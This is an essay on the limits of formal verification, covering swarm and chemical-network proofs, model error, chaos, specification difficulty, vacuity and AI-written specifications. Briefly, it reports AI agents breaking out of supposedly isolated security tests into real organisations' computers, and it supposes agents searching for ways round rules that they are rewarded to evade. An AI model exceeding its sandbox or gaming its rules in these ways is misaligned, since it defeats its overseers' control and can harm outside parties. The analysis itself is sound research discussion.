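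A working group at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, considered complex adaptive systems more generally in 2014. One of its examples was a city evacuation in which people's phones pass directions from one to the next. Engineers would want to prove that the directions reach everyone and never lead people in a circle. Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues write in *Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems* that this is hard because people join and leave, parts of the system may be unknown, and the phones' behaviour may change while the system is running.

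They also found it hard to combine probabilistic results about the parts. Two phones that each work 90% of the time will both be working 90% of the time if they always fail together, but only 80% if they never do. The group ended with a list of open questions and said the seminar had been too short for any significant developments.

*Rigorous Analysis of Idealised Pathfinding Ants in Higher-Order Logic* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2024) proves a theorem about ant colonies of any size. Real ants mark their paths with a chemical called pheromone and prefer paths with more of it. In one experiment, biologists connected a nest to food by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. Ants on the short branch returned sooner, so pheromone built up faster there, and in most trials the whole colony ended up using that branch.

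In the model, the short route has one stop between the nest and the food, and the long route has two. Every ant moves one place at each step, and an ant at a stop adds one unit of pheromone there. On leaving the nest or the food, an ant chooses the route whose next stop has more pheromone, or either route if the amounts are equal. The theorem applies when the short route's stop has more pheromone than either stop on the long route, both at the start and one step later. In that case, no ant is on the long route two steps after the start, however many ants there are, because every ant that leaves the nest or the food takes the short route, and an ant already on the long route needs at most two steps to finish its trip.

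However, the theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the short route already has more pheromone. Maggesi and Perini Brogi also simulated two ants that started without any pheromone. After 30 steps there were 13 possible states of the colony, and in one of them a stop on the long route had the most pheromone. The model's rules also imply that if both stops on the long route started with a large enough lead, the colony would use that route for ever. So the theorem shows only that ants keep to the shortest path once it has more pheromone, not that they find it.

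In a later presentation, *Analysing Collective Adaptive Systems by Proving Theorems*, Perini Brogi and Maggesi say the method's main drawback is the amount of human work it takes. AI agents have since taken over much of that work in software verification, so they could presumably do the same here. Researchers have also used proof assistants to show that certain tasks are impossible for a swarm. *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (2021) describes a framework for checking both impossibility proofs and proofs that an algorithm works, for mobile robots.

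### A mixture that changes colour at 17 billion molecules

Testing a small version of a large system can give the wrong answer even if the parts are identical and their rules never change. *Population-Induced Phase Transitions and the Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks* (Lathrop, Lutz and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with an imaginary mixture of molecules. All the molecules start at level 0. When two molecules of the same level react, they become one molecule of the next level and one coloured molecule, which is blue if the new level is below 34 and red otherwise. When a red molecule reacts with a blue one, both end up red.

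Making a level-1 molecule uses up two of the original molecules, making a level-2 molecule uses up four, and making a level-34 molecule uses up 2³⁴, about 17 billion. A mixture with fewer molecules than that can never produce a red molecule, so it ends up almost entirely blue. In a larger mixture, a red molecule must eventually form, and almost the whole mixture turns red. Lathrop and colleagues then added a reaction in which a level-67 molecule turns red molecules blue. With 2⁶⁷ molecules or more, about 1.5 × 10²⁰, the mixture ends up blue again.

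| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Worked as expected with 10 million molecules, but crashed with 100 million |
| Model checking | Proved that 100 molecules end up blue, but ran out of memory with 400 |
| Differential equations | Predicted blue |
| Theorem proving | Gave the correct final colour for every population |

Only the theorem prover showed that a realistic laboratory sample, which would lie between the two thresholds, would turn red. The proof relies on an invariant. If each molecule counts as the number of original molecules that went into its level, and coloured molecules count as zero, the total never exceeds the number at the start. The proof is the same length however many molecules there are. Lathrop and colleagues warn that such a mechanism is simple enough for somebody to hide in a larger network, by accident or on purpose.

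The theorem gives the mixture's final colour, but not how long the mixture takes to reach it. Above the upper threshold, there may be only one level-67 molecule turning red molecules blue, while around 10²⁰ red molecules turn blue ones red. If both reactions are about equally likely whenever the right pair meets, the mixture would stay almost entirely red for far longer than the age of the universe before turning blue. The proof that it eventually turns blue also assumes fairness, meaning that a reaction that keeps getting the chance to happen eventually does.

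### Replacing a crowd with its average

The differential equations in that study come from a mean-field approximation, which describes a population by the fraction of its members in each state, without tracking individuals. Suppose that in the evacuation each informed person tells one randomly chosen person the way out every minute. If x is the informed fraction, then x grows at a rate of x(1 − x) per minute, because it increases only when an uninformed person is told. Starting from 1%, the calculated time for half the people to be informed is about 4.6 minutes, whether there are a thousand people or a million.

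Kurtz's theorem gives conditions under which this is justified. If the rates depend smoothly on the fractions, then over any fixed length of time, the largest gap between the real fractions and the equation's solution tends to zero as the number of people, N, grows. The typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as many people make it ten times smaller. With a million people, 10,000 are informed at the start and their good and bad luck largely averages out, whereas with 100 people only one is, and if that person is a minute late in telling anyone, everyone else hears a minute late.

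Even with this guarantee, the gap can grow exponentially with time, because the system may amplify small early differences. The theorem also does not give the value of N needed for a particular system. For the coloured molecules, an N of 17 billion was not enough. Bortolussi and colleagues described verification methods based on mean-field models as still at an early stage.

Agents that adapt break the assumption that every agent follows the same fixed rule. One of the working group's examples is an electricity grid that charges less at quiet times. If every household's software moves its consumption to the cheapest hour, that hour becomes the new peak and the software has a reason to change its plan again, so an equation based on past behaviour may no longer be correct. Mathematicians use the theory of mean-field games to study agents that plan ahead. They usually look for an equilibrium,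 in which no agent could do better by changing its plan, but real agents may never reach one. Averaging also assumes that no individual has much influence, while a strategic agent may be trying to gain influence.

A group of AI agents that run on copies of the same model would break another assumption, that the parts make mistakes independently. Suppose 10,000 agents each make a certain mistake 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the share of agents making the mistake at any moment will almost always be between 9% and 11%. But if the mistake comes from a message that misleads either every copy or none, the share will be 0% or 100%, and adding more agents will not bring it closer to 10%.

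Proving much about what such a group would do would require knowing how the model responds to any message that another agent might send, and current verification tools cannot handle networks of that size. Engineers can still prove some things by assuming, as the seL4 team did for programs, that every agent may do anything. For example, if all payments pass through one small verified program with a daily limit, a proof can show that the agents never spend more than the limit, even if all 10,000 of them work together to get round it, but not that they spend the money on anything useful.

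## Can the real world be described exactly enough for a proof?

A proof that 10,000 AI agents cannot exceed a daily spending limit assumes that every payment goes through the verified program. If the agents find another way to pay, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to them. Model error is the difference between the environment model and the world. No proof can show that model error is small, because the proof would need its own description of the world, which could also be wrong.

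Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes a Cold War false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

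Smith saw no reason to think that proving the software correct would have exposed the problem. Verification compares a program with a model, and the designers' model of the sky left out the moon. A simulation would have had the same gap, because programmers build simulators from models too. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world, and that only use in real conditions tests that relation.

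He also shows how hard it is to describe even a simple environment. Suppose a manufacturer specifies that a refrigerator must stay between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer might put a running toaster inside it, turn it upside down or unplug it. Everyone would blame the customer, but a specification that excluded every kind of misuse would never end.

The philosopher James Fetzer drew a harsher conclusion in *Program verification* (1988). He held that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which have physical effects when a machine runs them. He concluded that no one could, even in theory, guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter of protest to the journal that had published his paper, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee.

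The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), accepted that there is a gap between a proof and the physical machine, but pointed out that all applied mathematics has such a gap. The gap is unusually narrow for computers, since people built them and know how they work. Barwise worried much more about the computer's surroundings, especially its users. He wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

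This seems the right way to treat Fetzer's argument. The argument rules out certainty about any physical object, including a bridge, but it doesn't show how inaccurate a particular model is or whether the error would matter.

### Known physics and the freezing point of water

In response to proposals such as Tegmark and Omohundro's, Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the error would matter a great deal for AI. He expected guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of an AI's physical behaviour over short periods. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but the tool guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the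 risk.

He thinks most serious threats from AI are too complex to model. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, he says, somebody would have to simulate the virus in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require a starting state. Scientists at Google who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes at the same level of detail.

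Dickson adds that a buyer who received a proof about a DNA synthesis machine would still have to check that the machine on the bench matched the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no secret changes. He doubted that AI would solve these problems in time. His doubts were about models and measurements, and he already expected AI to help with proofs, so the enormous improvement in AI provers since then doesn't refute him.

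Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday life. He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything people ordinarily experience. The theory holds up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. If Carroll is right, the lack of a final theory, which troubled Goertzel and Pitt, hardly matters for machines on Earth.

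A critic who offered to bet against this pointed out that nobody has derived the freezing point of water from particle physics alone. Scientists use different approximations for fluids, semiconductors and optical fibres, and choose them with the help of experiments. Somebody who knew the fundamental theory but had never seen water freeze would not know what kinds of ice it forms under pressure. So if the theory were slightly wrong about water, people might not notice.

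Someone who had worked on molecular simulations took Omohundro's side. He argued that an imaginary computer of unlimited power could start from the Standard Model, with no adjustable numbers, and get the right freezing point. It would first calculate the properties of the nuclei from the strong nuclear force. After that, it would need to consider only nuclei, electrons and light, and physicists have tested their theory of these to about one part in 100 million. He conceded that real computers can't carry out that first step, because direct calculations could handle only about two particles in a nucleus, and an oxygen nucleus has 16.

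Both of them doubted that any of this would make formal verification workable. A law of nature is little use in a proof if nobody can calculate its consequences. But a proof may not need those consequences. The proof about the thermostat, for example, needed only bounds on how fast a room warms and cools.

Omohundro also claimed that if a system is safe, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only of statements that are true in every world that fits the axioms. Suppose the axioms state only that a room's temperature changes by at most half a degree a minute. A well-insulated room with a good heater may never get cold, but no proof from those axioms can show it, because a room that gets cold through an open window can fit them too.

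### Designing around complexity

Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can choose systems whose important properties are easy to prove. His example is a weight on a spring. An engineer could calculate its position at every moment, but it is simpler to use the fact that its total energy stays the same. If somebody pulls the weight 10 centimetres from its resting place and lets go, it can never be more than 10 centimetres away, because moving farther would take more energy than it has. The simple model leaves out friction, but friction only takes energy away, so the bound still holds despite this particular error.

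He would treat DNA synthesis similarly. The machine would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an authority, and would erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. It wouldn't have to predict what a sequence does in the human body. The theorem would then be about the signature check and the tamper protection, which are far easier to model than a body. Somebody would still have to decide which sequences to sign, and no theorem would cover that judgement.

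Even for ordinary machines, it is hard to know how much detail a model needs. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. Omohundro took the accident as a reason to demand provable bounds on failures. Another participant in the discussion asked how anyone would prove that the ship would keep its power. The proof is trivial in a circuit diagram where the power supply never fails, but impossible at the level of atoms. Engineers would have to choose a level of detail in between and list the faults they had thought of.

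One objection to proofs of harmlessness is that a program may run in an open environment, where it can affect machines whose code its author doesn't have. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to databases on the internet, and an old server runs version 5.1.32 of the database software MySQL, with an undiscovered fault that a certain sequence of ordinary requests would trigger. The program's author can prove which requests the program sends, but to prove that they do no damage, the author would need the code of every server the program might contact. This difficulty doesn't come from physics, since all these machines are digital and anyone who had the code could simulate them exactly.

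Omohundro proposes that the server's owner supply the proof. If the owner proves that no sequence of requests can break the server, it no longer matters who sends them. This theorem is much more promising because the owner has the code. But this approach protects only the servers that somebody has rebuilt, and Omohundro expects a dangerous period in which older systems remain exposed.

### When small errors double

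Measurement error limits prediction even if the physical laws are known exactly. Suppose an engineer measures an object's position to within 1 millimetre, and the error in the predicted position doubles every 2 seconds. After 40 seconds the error has doubled 20 times, to 2²⁰ millimetres, or about 1 kilometre. An instrument a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only 20 seconds, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement, to within the width of a few atoms, would add only another 20 seconds.

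Systems in which small errors grow like this are called chaotic if their motion also stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating pattern. Dickson's phrase "short periods of time" fairly describes how far ahead anyone can predict them from a single measurement.

A control system, however, can keep measuring. If it measures the object's position to within 1 millimetre every 2 seconds, the error never exceeds 2 millimetres. A person balances a broom upright on one hand in much the same way, by watching it and moving their hand, even though nobody could predict where an unattended broom would be leaning after a minute. A proof about such a controller has to cover only the time between measurements, provided the controller can correct the error that builds up in that time.

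Some statements about chaotic systems hold for ever without any new measurements. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a highly simplified model of rising warm air. It has three quantities, x, y and z, whose rates of change are x′, y′ and z′:

x′ = 10(y − x)

y′ = x(28 − z) − y

z′ = xy − (8/3)z

Two paths that start almost at the same point soon separate completely. Yet a short calculation shows that no path escapes to infinity. Let D be the distance from the point (0, 0, 38). The equations imply that D² changes at twice this rate:

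963 − 10x² − y² − (8/3)(z − 19)²

(The first number is exactly 962⅔.) Far from the centre, the negative terms are larger in size than 963, and the whole expression is negative wherever D is 40 or more. So every path eventually comes within 40 of the centre and stays there.

Drawings of the paths look like a butterfly's wings, a shape mathematicians call an attractor because paths that start nearby approach it. For decades nobody could prove that the equations had a chaotic attractor, because computers round their numbers and the rounding errors grow like any others. Warwick Tucker announced a proof in 1999. His program covered part of a plane with small boxes and calculated where all the points in each box could be when they next crossed the plane. It rounded outwards every time, so the result included every possible path. The boxes stretched, as expected in a chaotic system, but always landed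 inside the region he had started with. Near the origin, where the motion almost stops, he used a separate mathematical argument.

The program had to follow each box for only one trip, just as the thermostat's proof had to cover only one minute. Tucker's theorem also implies that almost all paths starting near the attractor have the same long-run averages. It further implies that the attractor persists if the equations change slightly, so the numbers 10, 28 and 8/3 don't have to be exact.

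So chaos can leave bounds and averages provable, even though it prevents a forecast of where a particular path will be next week. Whether it prevents a safety proof depends on the requirement. Keeping a robot arm inside its cage only requires a bound, so chaos need not prevent a proof. Showing that two drifting objects won't collide next Tuesday requires a forecast, so if their motion is chaotic, an engineer would need to steer one of them or keep measuring. Tucker's theorem also covers only Lorenz's three equations, which leave out much of what real air does.

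### Software that controls moving things

Suppose an engineer has an exact model of a hybrid system, such as a thermostat and its room, and wants to know whether the system can ever reach a bad state. Computer scientists call this the reachability problem. For some hybrid systems, a computer can always solve it.

The best-known examples are timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s. Their only continuous quantities are clocks, which all run at the same speed. The software can compare a clock with a whole number or reset it to zero. For example, at a level crossing, the barrier might have to be down within one minute of a signal, and the train might take at least two minutes to arrive.

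The clocks have infinitely many possible readings, but most differences between readings don't matter. If two clocks show 1.3 and 0.7 minutes, the second will reach a whole number first. The same is true if they show 1.2 and 0.9, so a model checker can treat both pairs as one case. Once a clock has passed the largest number in the rules, its exact reading no longer matters. This leaves a finite number of cases to check.

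In 1995 Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya extended the result to quantities that change at any rate between fixed bounds, such as 0.1 to 0.5 degrees a minute. But the system must reset a quantity whenever its bounds change, and a room's temperature isn't reset when the heater comes on. Without that condition the general problem is undecidable, even if every quantity but one is a clock and the other only switches between two speeds. Such a system can store an arbitrarily large number in the exact value of a quantity, so it can simulate any computer program.

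The thermostat doesn't meet the condition, but it was still easy to verify. Physical quantities are also too noisy to store unlimited digits, so the undecidability theorem depends on a precision that physical machines don't have.

### Are complex systems beyond mathematics?

In their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict it reliably. They count brains, language and even turbulent water as complex systems. In such systems, what happens next can depend on a long history, not just the last step or two, and averages over time and space lose essential information. They conclude that AGI is impossible, and that self-driving cars can't have the reliability a mathematical proof would provide.

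In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) replies that this argument confuses two claims. Landgrebe and Smith give evidence that no known mathematical method can model complex systems, but they assert that no method ever could. They support that assertion with the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who ruled out the revolution in mathematics that such a method would require. Rapaport contrasts this with the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. He suggests that before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, physicists might have argued that understanding physics was impossible too.

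Rapaport is right that they have not proved an impossibility. He also argues that an AGI wouldn't need a perfect model of the world, since people get by with partial ones. This is a good defence of AGI, but it does little to support proofs about AGI, because a theorem has to cover every case, while a driver can drive well with a picture of the road that is only usually right. Someone could therefore consistently believe that AGI is possible and that nobody will ever prove much about its effects.

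Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a mathematical argument when they claim that any approximation of a complex system will fail because its results deviate exponentially from reality. But errors also grow exponentially in the Lorenz equations, and people have still proved bounds and averages for them, so the conclusion doesn't follow. However, nobody has found an expression that plays the part of D for a brain or a city, and there may not be a useful one.

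### People and adversaries

People are the part of the environment that engineers find hardest to describe. Smith points out that designers must therefore choose between keeping people out of the system, which makes proofs easier, and letting them intervene, which allows someone to recognize a false alarm of a Soviet attack because Khrushchev is in New York. Designers often compromise by proving how the machine responds to each operator action. Such a proof doesn't guarantee that operators will choose the right action.

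Another approach is to assume that people may do anything physically possible, but a useful machine often can't guarantee safety under that assumption. For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 19 metres to stop if it reacts within half a second and brakes hard. Suppose a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side. At a run of 3 metres per second, the pedestrian can be in front of the car in two-thirds of a second, and the car can't stop in time. To prove that the car never hits anyone, the engineer must make it drive very slowly past every pavement or assume that pedestrians don't suddenly run into the road, which they sometimes do.

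Small model errors become much more dangerous when there are adversaries. Suppose a model is wrong in one situation in a billion. A user who meets a thousand random situations a day would take about 2,700 years, on average, to meet one the model gets wrong. An attacker who can identify that situation can create it on the first day.

In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses the same memory cells over and over until the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring cells. This can't happen in the digital model of memory. Omohundro proposes modelling the electronics as well and proving that programs never produce the dangerous access patterns. That would close a known gap, but the designers had to learn about the effect before they could include it in the model.

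He also pointed to the world's five million bridges as evidence that engineers' models work. He suggested that AI could prove a new bridge follows the established design rules. A critic replied that those rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still fell down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary.

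An AI under test can itself break the assumptions. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests that were supposed to be closed off from the outside world.

An assumption can also be true when engineers check it and false later. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. If visibility gets worse, the car has to detect the change and work out what it means for safety. A learned model that predicts traffic well may not help, because it may contain no explicit record of the conditions the safety argument depends on.

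## Can acceptable behaviour be written as a formula?

Suppose engineers had a perfect model of a delivery robot's surroundings and a prover that could settle any question about the model. They could find out whether the robot would ever come within 10 centimetres of a wall, but somebody would have to turn "acceptably" into a formula before they could find out whether it would behave acceptably. Goertzel and Pitt raised the same problem about friendliness.

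For some programs, acceptable behaviour can be written as a formula. A sorting routine must return the same items it was given, in increasing order. Even this specification is easy to get wrong. *claimcheck* (Amster, An and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the specification requires only increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

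In *Specifications Don't Exist*, the verification company Galois argues that formal verification has succeeded with compilers, parsers, cryptographic libraries and small kernels because they are naturally easy to specify. These systems have clear boundaries and mathematically simple requirements that change little over time, and their designers and users agree on what they want. Galois thinks verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive but not difficult, whereas nobody could even start verifying a web browser, because nobody can state precisely what it should do.

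Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format, which already has an official standard. Many real files break the standard, and PDF readers try to repair them because users blame the reader if a file won't open. Each reader repairs them slightly differently. For most of the files in a large collection, Galois couldn't tell whether they should count as good or bad. Its finished specification matched neither what PDF readers do nor what Galois thought they should do.

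Galois suspects that nobody could write a precise and coherent specification for most systems. The PDF example supports the weaker claim that a PDF reader would be easier to specify if it rejected every non-standard file, but few people would want to use it.

Seshia and colleagues list specification among their five challenges for verified AI. Nobody has a formula for which pictures show a person, so they recommend specifying the behaviour of a whole car, such as its distance from objects, while leaving its vision module unspecified. But the proof must then connect the pixels to the objects, so much of the difficulty shifts from writing the specification to modelling the camera and the street.

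### Intentions, actions and outcomes

Jilk distinguishes between what an agent intends, what it does and what happens as a result. For a delivery robot, an intention might be the goal "avoid people" in its planning software. An action is a command to a motor, and an outcome might be that a passer-by breaks an ankle.

Intentions are the easiest to prove things about, because they are symbols inside a program. But such a proof may mean little. Jilk imagines developers who write a component to report whether the agent will choose a good action, but make it always report "good". They can easily prove that it always does, while the rest of the agent does anything. Practical designs are more sensible, with a logical decision-maker on top of separate software for seeing and moving. But if the vision software mistakes a person for a coat stand, the robot can hit the person even though the decision-maker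 follows all its rules.

Rules about actions cover more, and a program can check each command before it reaches the motors. But people care about actions mainly because of their outcomes. Jilk considers the rule "never kill a human", assuming that the agent can recognise humans. Somebody still has to define "kill". A list of methods, such as weapons and poisons, will be incomplete, and an agent that gains from a death will find a method that isn't listed. The rule "do not be the cause of a human's death" needs no list, but somebody must define "cause" and decide, for instance, whether a robot causes a death by delivering peanuts to someone with an allergy.

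A proof about outcomes needs a model of how motor commands lead to injuries such as broken ankles. Jilk concludes that nobody can be certain of good outcomes from a general AI in the physical world, though he accepts that verification can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain. The collision-avoidance theorem for two aircraft is an example. The outcome it covers is the distance between the aircraft, which depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, while harm depends on far more.

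### "The delivery robot harms nobody"

Suppose an engineer replaces "the delivery robot harms nobody" with this requirement: the robot's speed is below 1 metre per second whenever a detected person is within 2 metres. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest detected person and v is the speed, the formula is

at every moment, if d < 2 then v < 1

An engineer can prove this for a suitable robot. Suppose its top speed is 2 metres per second, and it starts braking within 0.1 seconds and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. Slowing from 2 to 1 metre per second takes up to 0.6 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.95 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 0.9 metres. So the robot must start to react when the person is 3.85 metres away. The proof assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second and that the camera detects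 everyone by the time they are 3.85 metres away. If people can step out of a doorway 1 metre from the robot, the second assumption is false, and the engineer must slow the robot near doorways or change the formula to allow it time to brake.

The theorem is nontrivial, but it is a poor substitute for the original sentence:

| Situation | Does the robot obey the formula? | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
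| It drives at 2 metres per second into someone the camera has missed | Yes | No |
| It stops across a fire exit during a fire | Yes | No |
| It drops a 20-kilogram box on someone's foot while moving slowly | Yes | No |
| It passes at 1.5 metres per second, 1 metre from a person behind a glass wall | No | Yes |
| It speeds up beside its owner to get out of a wheelchair's way | No | Probably |

The word "detected" causes the worst problem. If somebody tapes over the camera, the robot detects nobody and satisfies the formula at any speed. An engineer could delete the word, but the proof would then have to assume that the camera never misses anyone, which is false of real cameras.

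The engineer can also add a rule about fire exits and an exception for glass walls. The exception requires the robot to recognise glass, and a mistake could now injure someone. Each change deals with a case somebody has thought of and makes the formula harder for other people to check.

### Theorems that prove nothing

A robot that never moves satisfies its formula, as the unplugged thermostat does. The engineer could also assume the conclusion, by supposing that people always stay at least 2 metres away from a robot moving at 1 metre per second or more. The theorem would then be true even of a robot with no brakes, although the assumption sounds like a reasonable description of how people behave.

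Engineers call it vacuity when a system satisfies a formula for a trivial reason. A common example is "every request is eventually granted", which is true of any system that never receives a request. Beer and colleagues, as quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), found that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design. They reported that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model.

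A tool can test for vacuity by changing part of the formula and checking it again. If it replaces "v < 1" with something impossible, the formula requires that no detected person is ever within 2 metres. If the robot still passes, no detected person ever comes that close in the model, and the original proof did not establish that the robot slows down. If the tool replaces "d < 2" with something always true, the formula requires the robot to stay below 1 metre per second all the time. A robot that never moves passes this too, so the tool gives a warning. It would give the same warning about a useful robot with a top speed of 0.9 metres per second, so a person has to look at the result.

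When each part occurs only once in the formula, the test needs only about one extra run of the model checker per part. *LASA* (2025) notes that the test can be much harder when a part occurs several times. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as standard, but developers have no equivalent for the hand-written checks they use to decide whether an AI agent has finished a task.

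A robot can pass these tests without a warning and still never deliver a parcel, for example by driving round an empty corner at 2 metres per second and slowing down whenever anyone comes near. To rule this out, the engineer needs a liveness property, such as "every parcel eventually arrives", and must assume that nobody blocks the corridor for ever.

The tests also miss the assumption that people keep their distance from a fast robot. An engineer can detect it by replacing the robot's software in the model with software that may do anything. If the proof still works, it doesn't depend on the robot's design. Contradictory assumptions are easier to find, because they let the tool prove that 1 equals 2.

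A verifier can accept a program without checking that it gives the right answer. For *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write programs in Dafny by following another team's published method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result. For those programs, the verifier had checked only that they halted and met some other basic conditions. The method's example prompt had no postcondition either, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting "verified" as a single percentage, not the method.

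### Proving something narrower

Many useful requirements are easy to write because they cover very little. Galois gives the example of the borrow checker in the programming language Rust, which checks that a program will not cause memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. A program that passes may still do other unwanted things, but attackers can't exploit that kind of error in it. The checker runs automatically each time a programmer compiles the code, and nobody has to define what the program is for.

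The engineer could likewise limit the robot to 1 metre per second at all times. A 50-kilogram robot has 100 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and 25 at 1 metre per second, so the limit makes every collision much milder, including those with people the camera has missed. The proof needs no model of people or cameras. Deliveries would take longer, and the robot could still block a fire exit.

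This seems the best use of formal specifications for machines that work among people. But several narrow theorems together don't prove that a system will harm nobody, and the gaps matter more when the system is more capable. A delivery robot will block a fire exit only by accident, but an AI agent that is rewarded for something the rules were meant to prevent may search for a way round them. Jilk warns of this with the rule "never kill a human".

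### Can AI write the specification?

Seshia and colleagues suggest inferring rough specifications for learned components from examples of their behaviour, a technique called specification mining. For instance, a program could look for formulas that were true throughout a year of robot deliveries in which nobody got hurt. Some of these formulas would be true only by coincidence, such as "the robot never turns left on a Thursday". If the robot often parked across the fire exit that year, the inferred specification would allow it.

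AI can also translate English into formulas. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for instructions to robots, using a small model to answer a fixed set of questions about each instruction. Such a system could translate "slow down near people" once somebody had defined "near", but it could not work out what counts as harm from the instruction "harm nobody".

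Even an incomplete specification can help find mistakes. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. A proof needs a more complete specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* reports that, in a manual check of specifications for programs that AI had successfully verified, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

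*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. In a simplified example, the task is to find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any place where the number occurs is too weak, and one that doesn't allow the answer "not found" is too strong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

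Models often fail to write a correct specification for a problem they can solve in code. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and found that it had solved 153 of them in ordinary code. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) report in *VeriContest* that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of problems but correct specifications for only 57.2%. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. Claude Opus 5 formalised all 30 sample problems in *AuXSpec* (2026), but it could repair its drafts, and 30 problems are too few to show that errors have become rare.

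A model that sees the program may also describe what the program does instead of what it should do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty programs and their requirements, and had the models write specifications. Only about a quarter of the specifications clearly matched the requirements. A good specification should make verification fail for a faulty program, but the verifier accepted the program in 185 of 2,709 cases. In 111 of these, the specification had copied the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose it. The models might have done better with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had switched off.

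Asking an AI whether a draft is right helps only partly. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own drafts, it approved 49 of 191 wrong ones. Amster and colleagues do better by having one model translate the formula back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compare that translation with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first item from a list, but the translation showed that the formula removed the last. The method averaged 88% to 93% accuracy on faithful and faulty specifications, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both the requirement and the formula. It helped weaker judges most and gave the strongest one no advantage.

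Testing specifications against known wrong answers also works well. Xie and colleagues used this method to find 60 overly weak specifications that human experts had already reviewed. One accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list.

All these checks require someone to know the right answers. Contest problems come with tests, and Agarwal and colleagues also used inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. For the robot, people would have to supply the verdicts, as in the table of situations above. An AI could suggest new situations, draft a formula that fits the verdicts and point out verdicts that conflict. But Galois has found that clients, when asked whether a specification should allow some unusual behaviour, often say they have never thought about it.

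## What can be guaranteed when the environment is only partly known?

Even when everyone agrees on a formula, an engineer has to prove that it holds in an environment nobody fully knows. One approach is to state what the system needs from its environment and guarantee its behavior only when those needs are met. Computer scientists call this a contract, which pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the system. Proofs that use such pairs are called assume-guarantee reasoning.

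The thermostat theorem was a simple contract. Contracts are more useful when one part's guarantee is another part's assumption. Suppose a data centre has a cooling unit and racks of servers. The cooling unit's contract is that if the servers have produced at most 100 kilowatts of heat in every minute so far, the air will be below 25 degrees in the next minute. The servers' contract is that if the air has been below 25 degrees in every minute so far, they produce at most 100 kilowatts in this one. The servers need this assumption because they run their fans faster when hot, which uses more power. Two companies can each prove their own contract without seeing the other's design.

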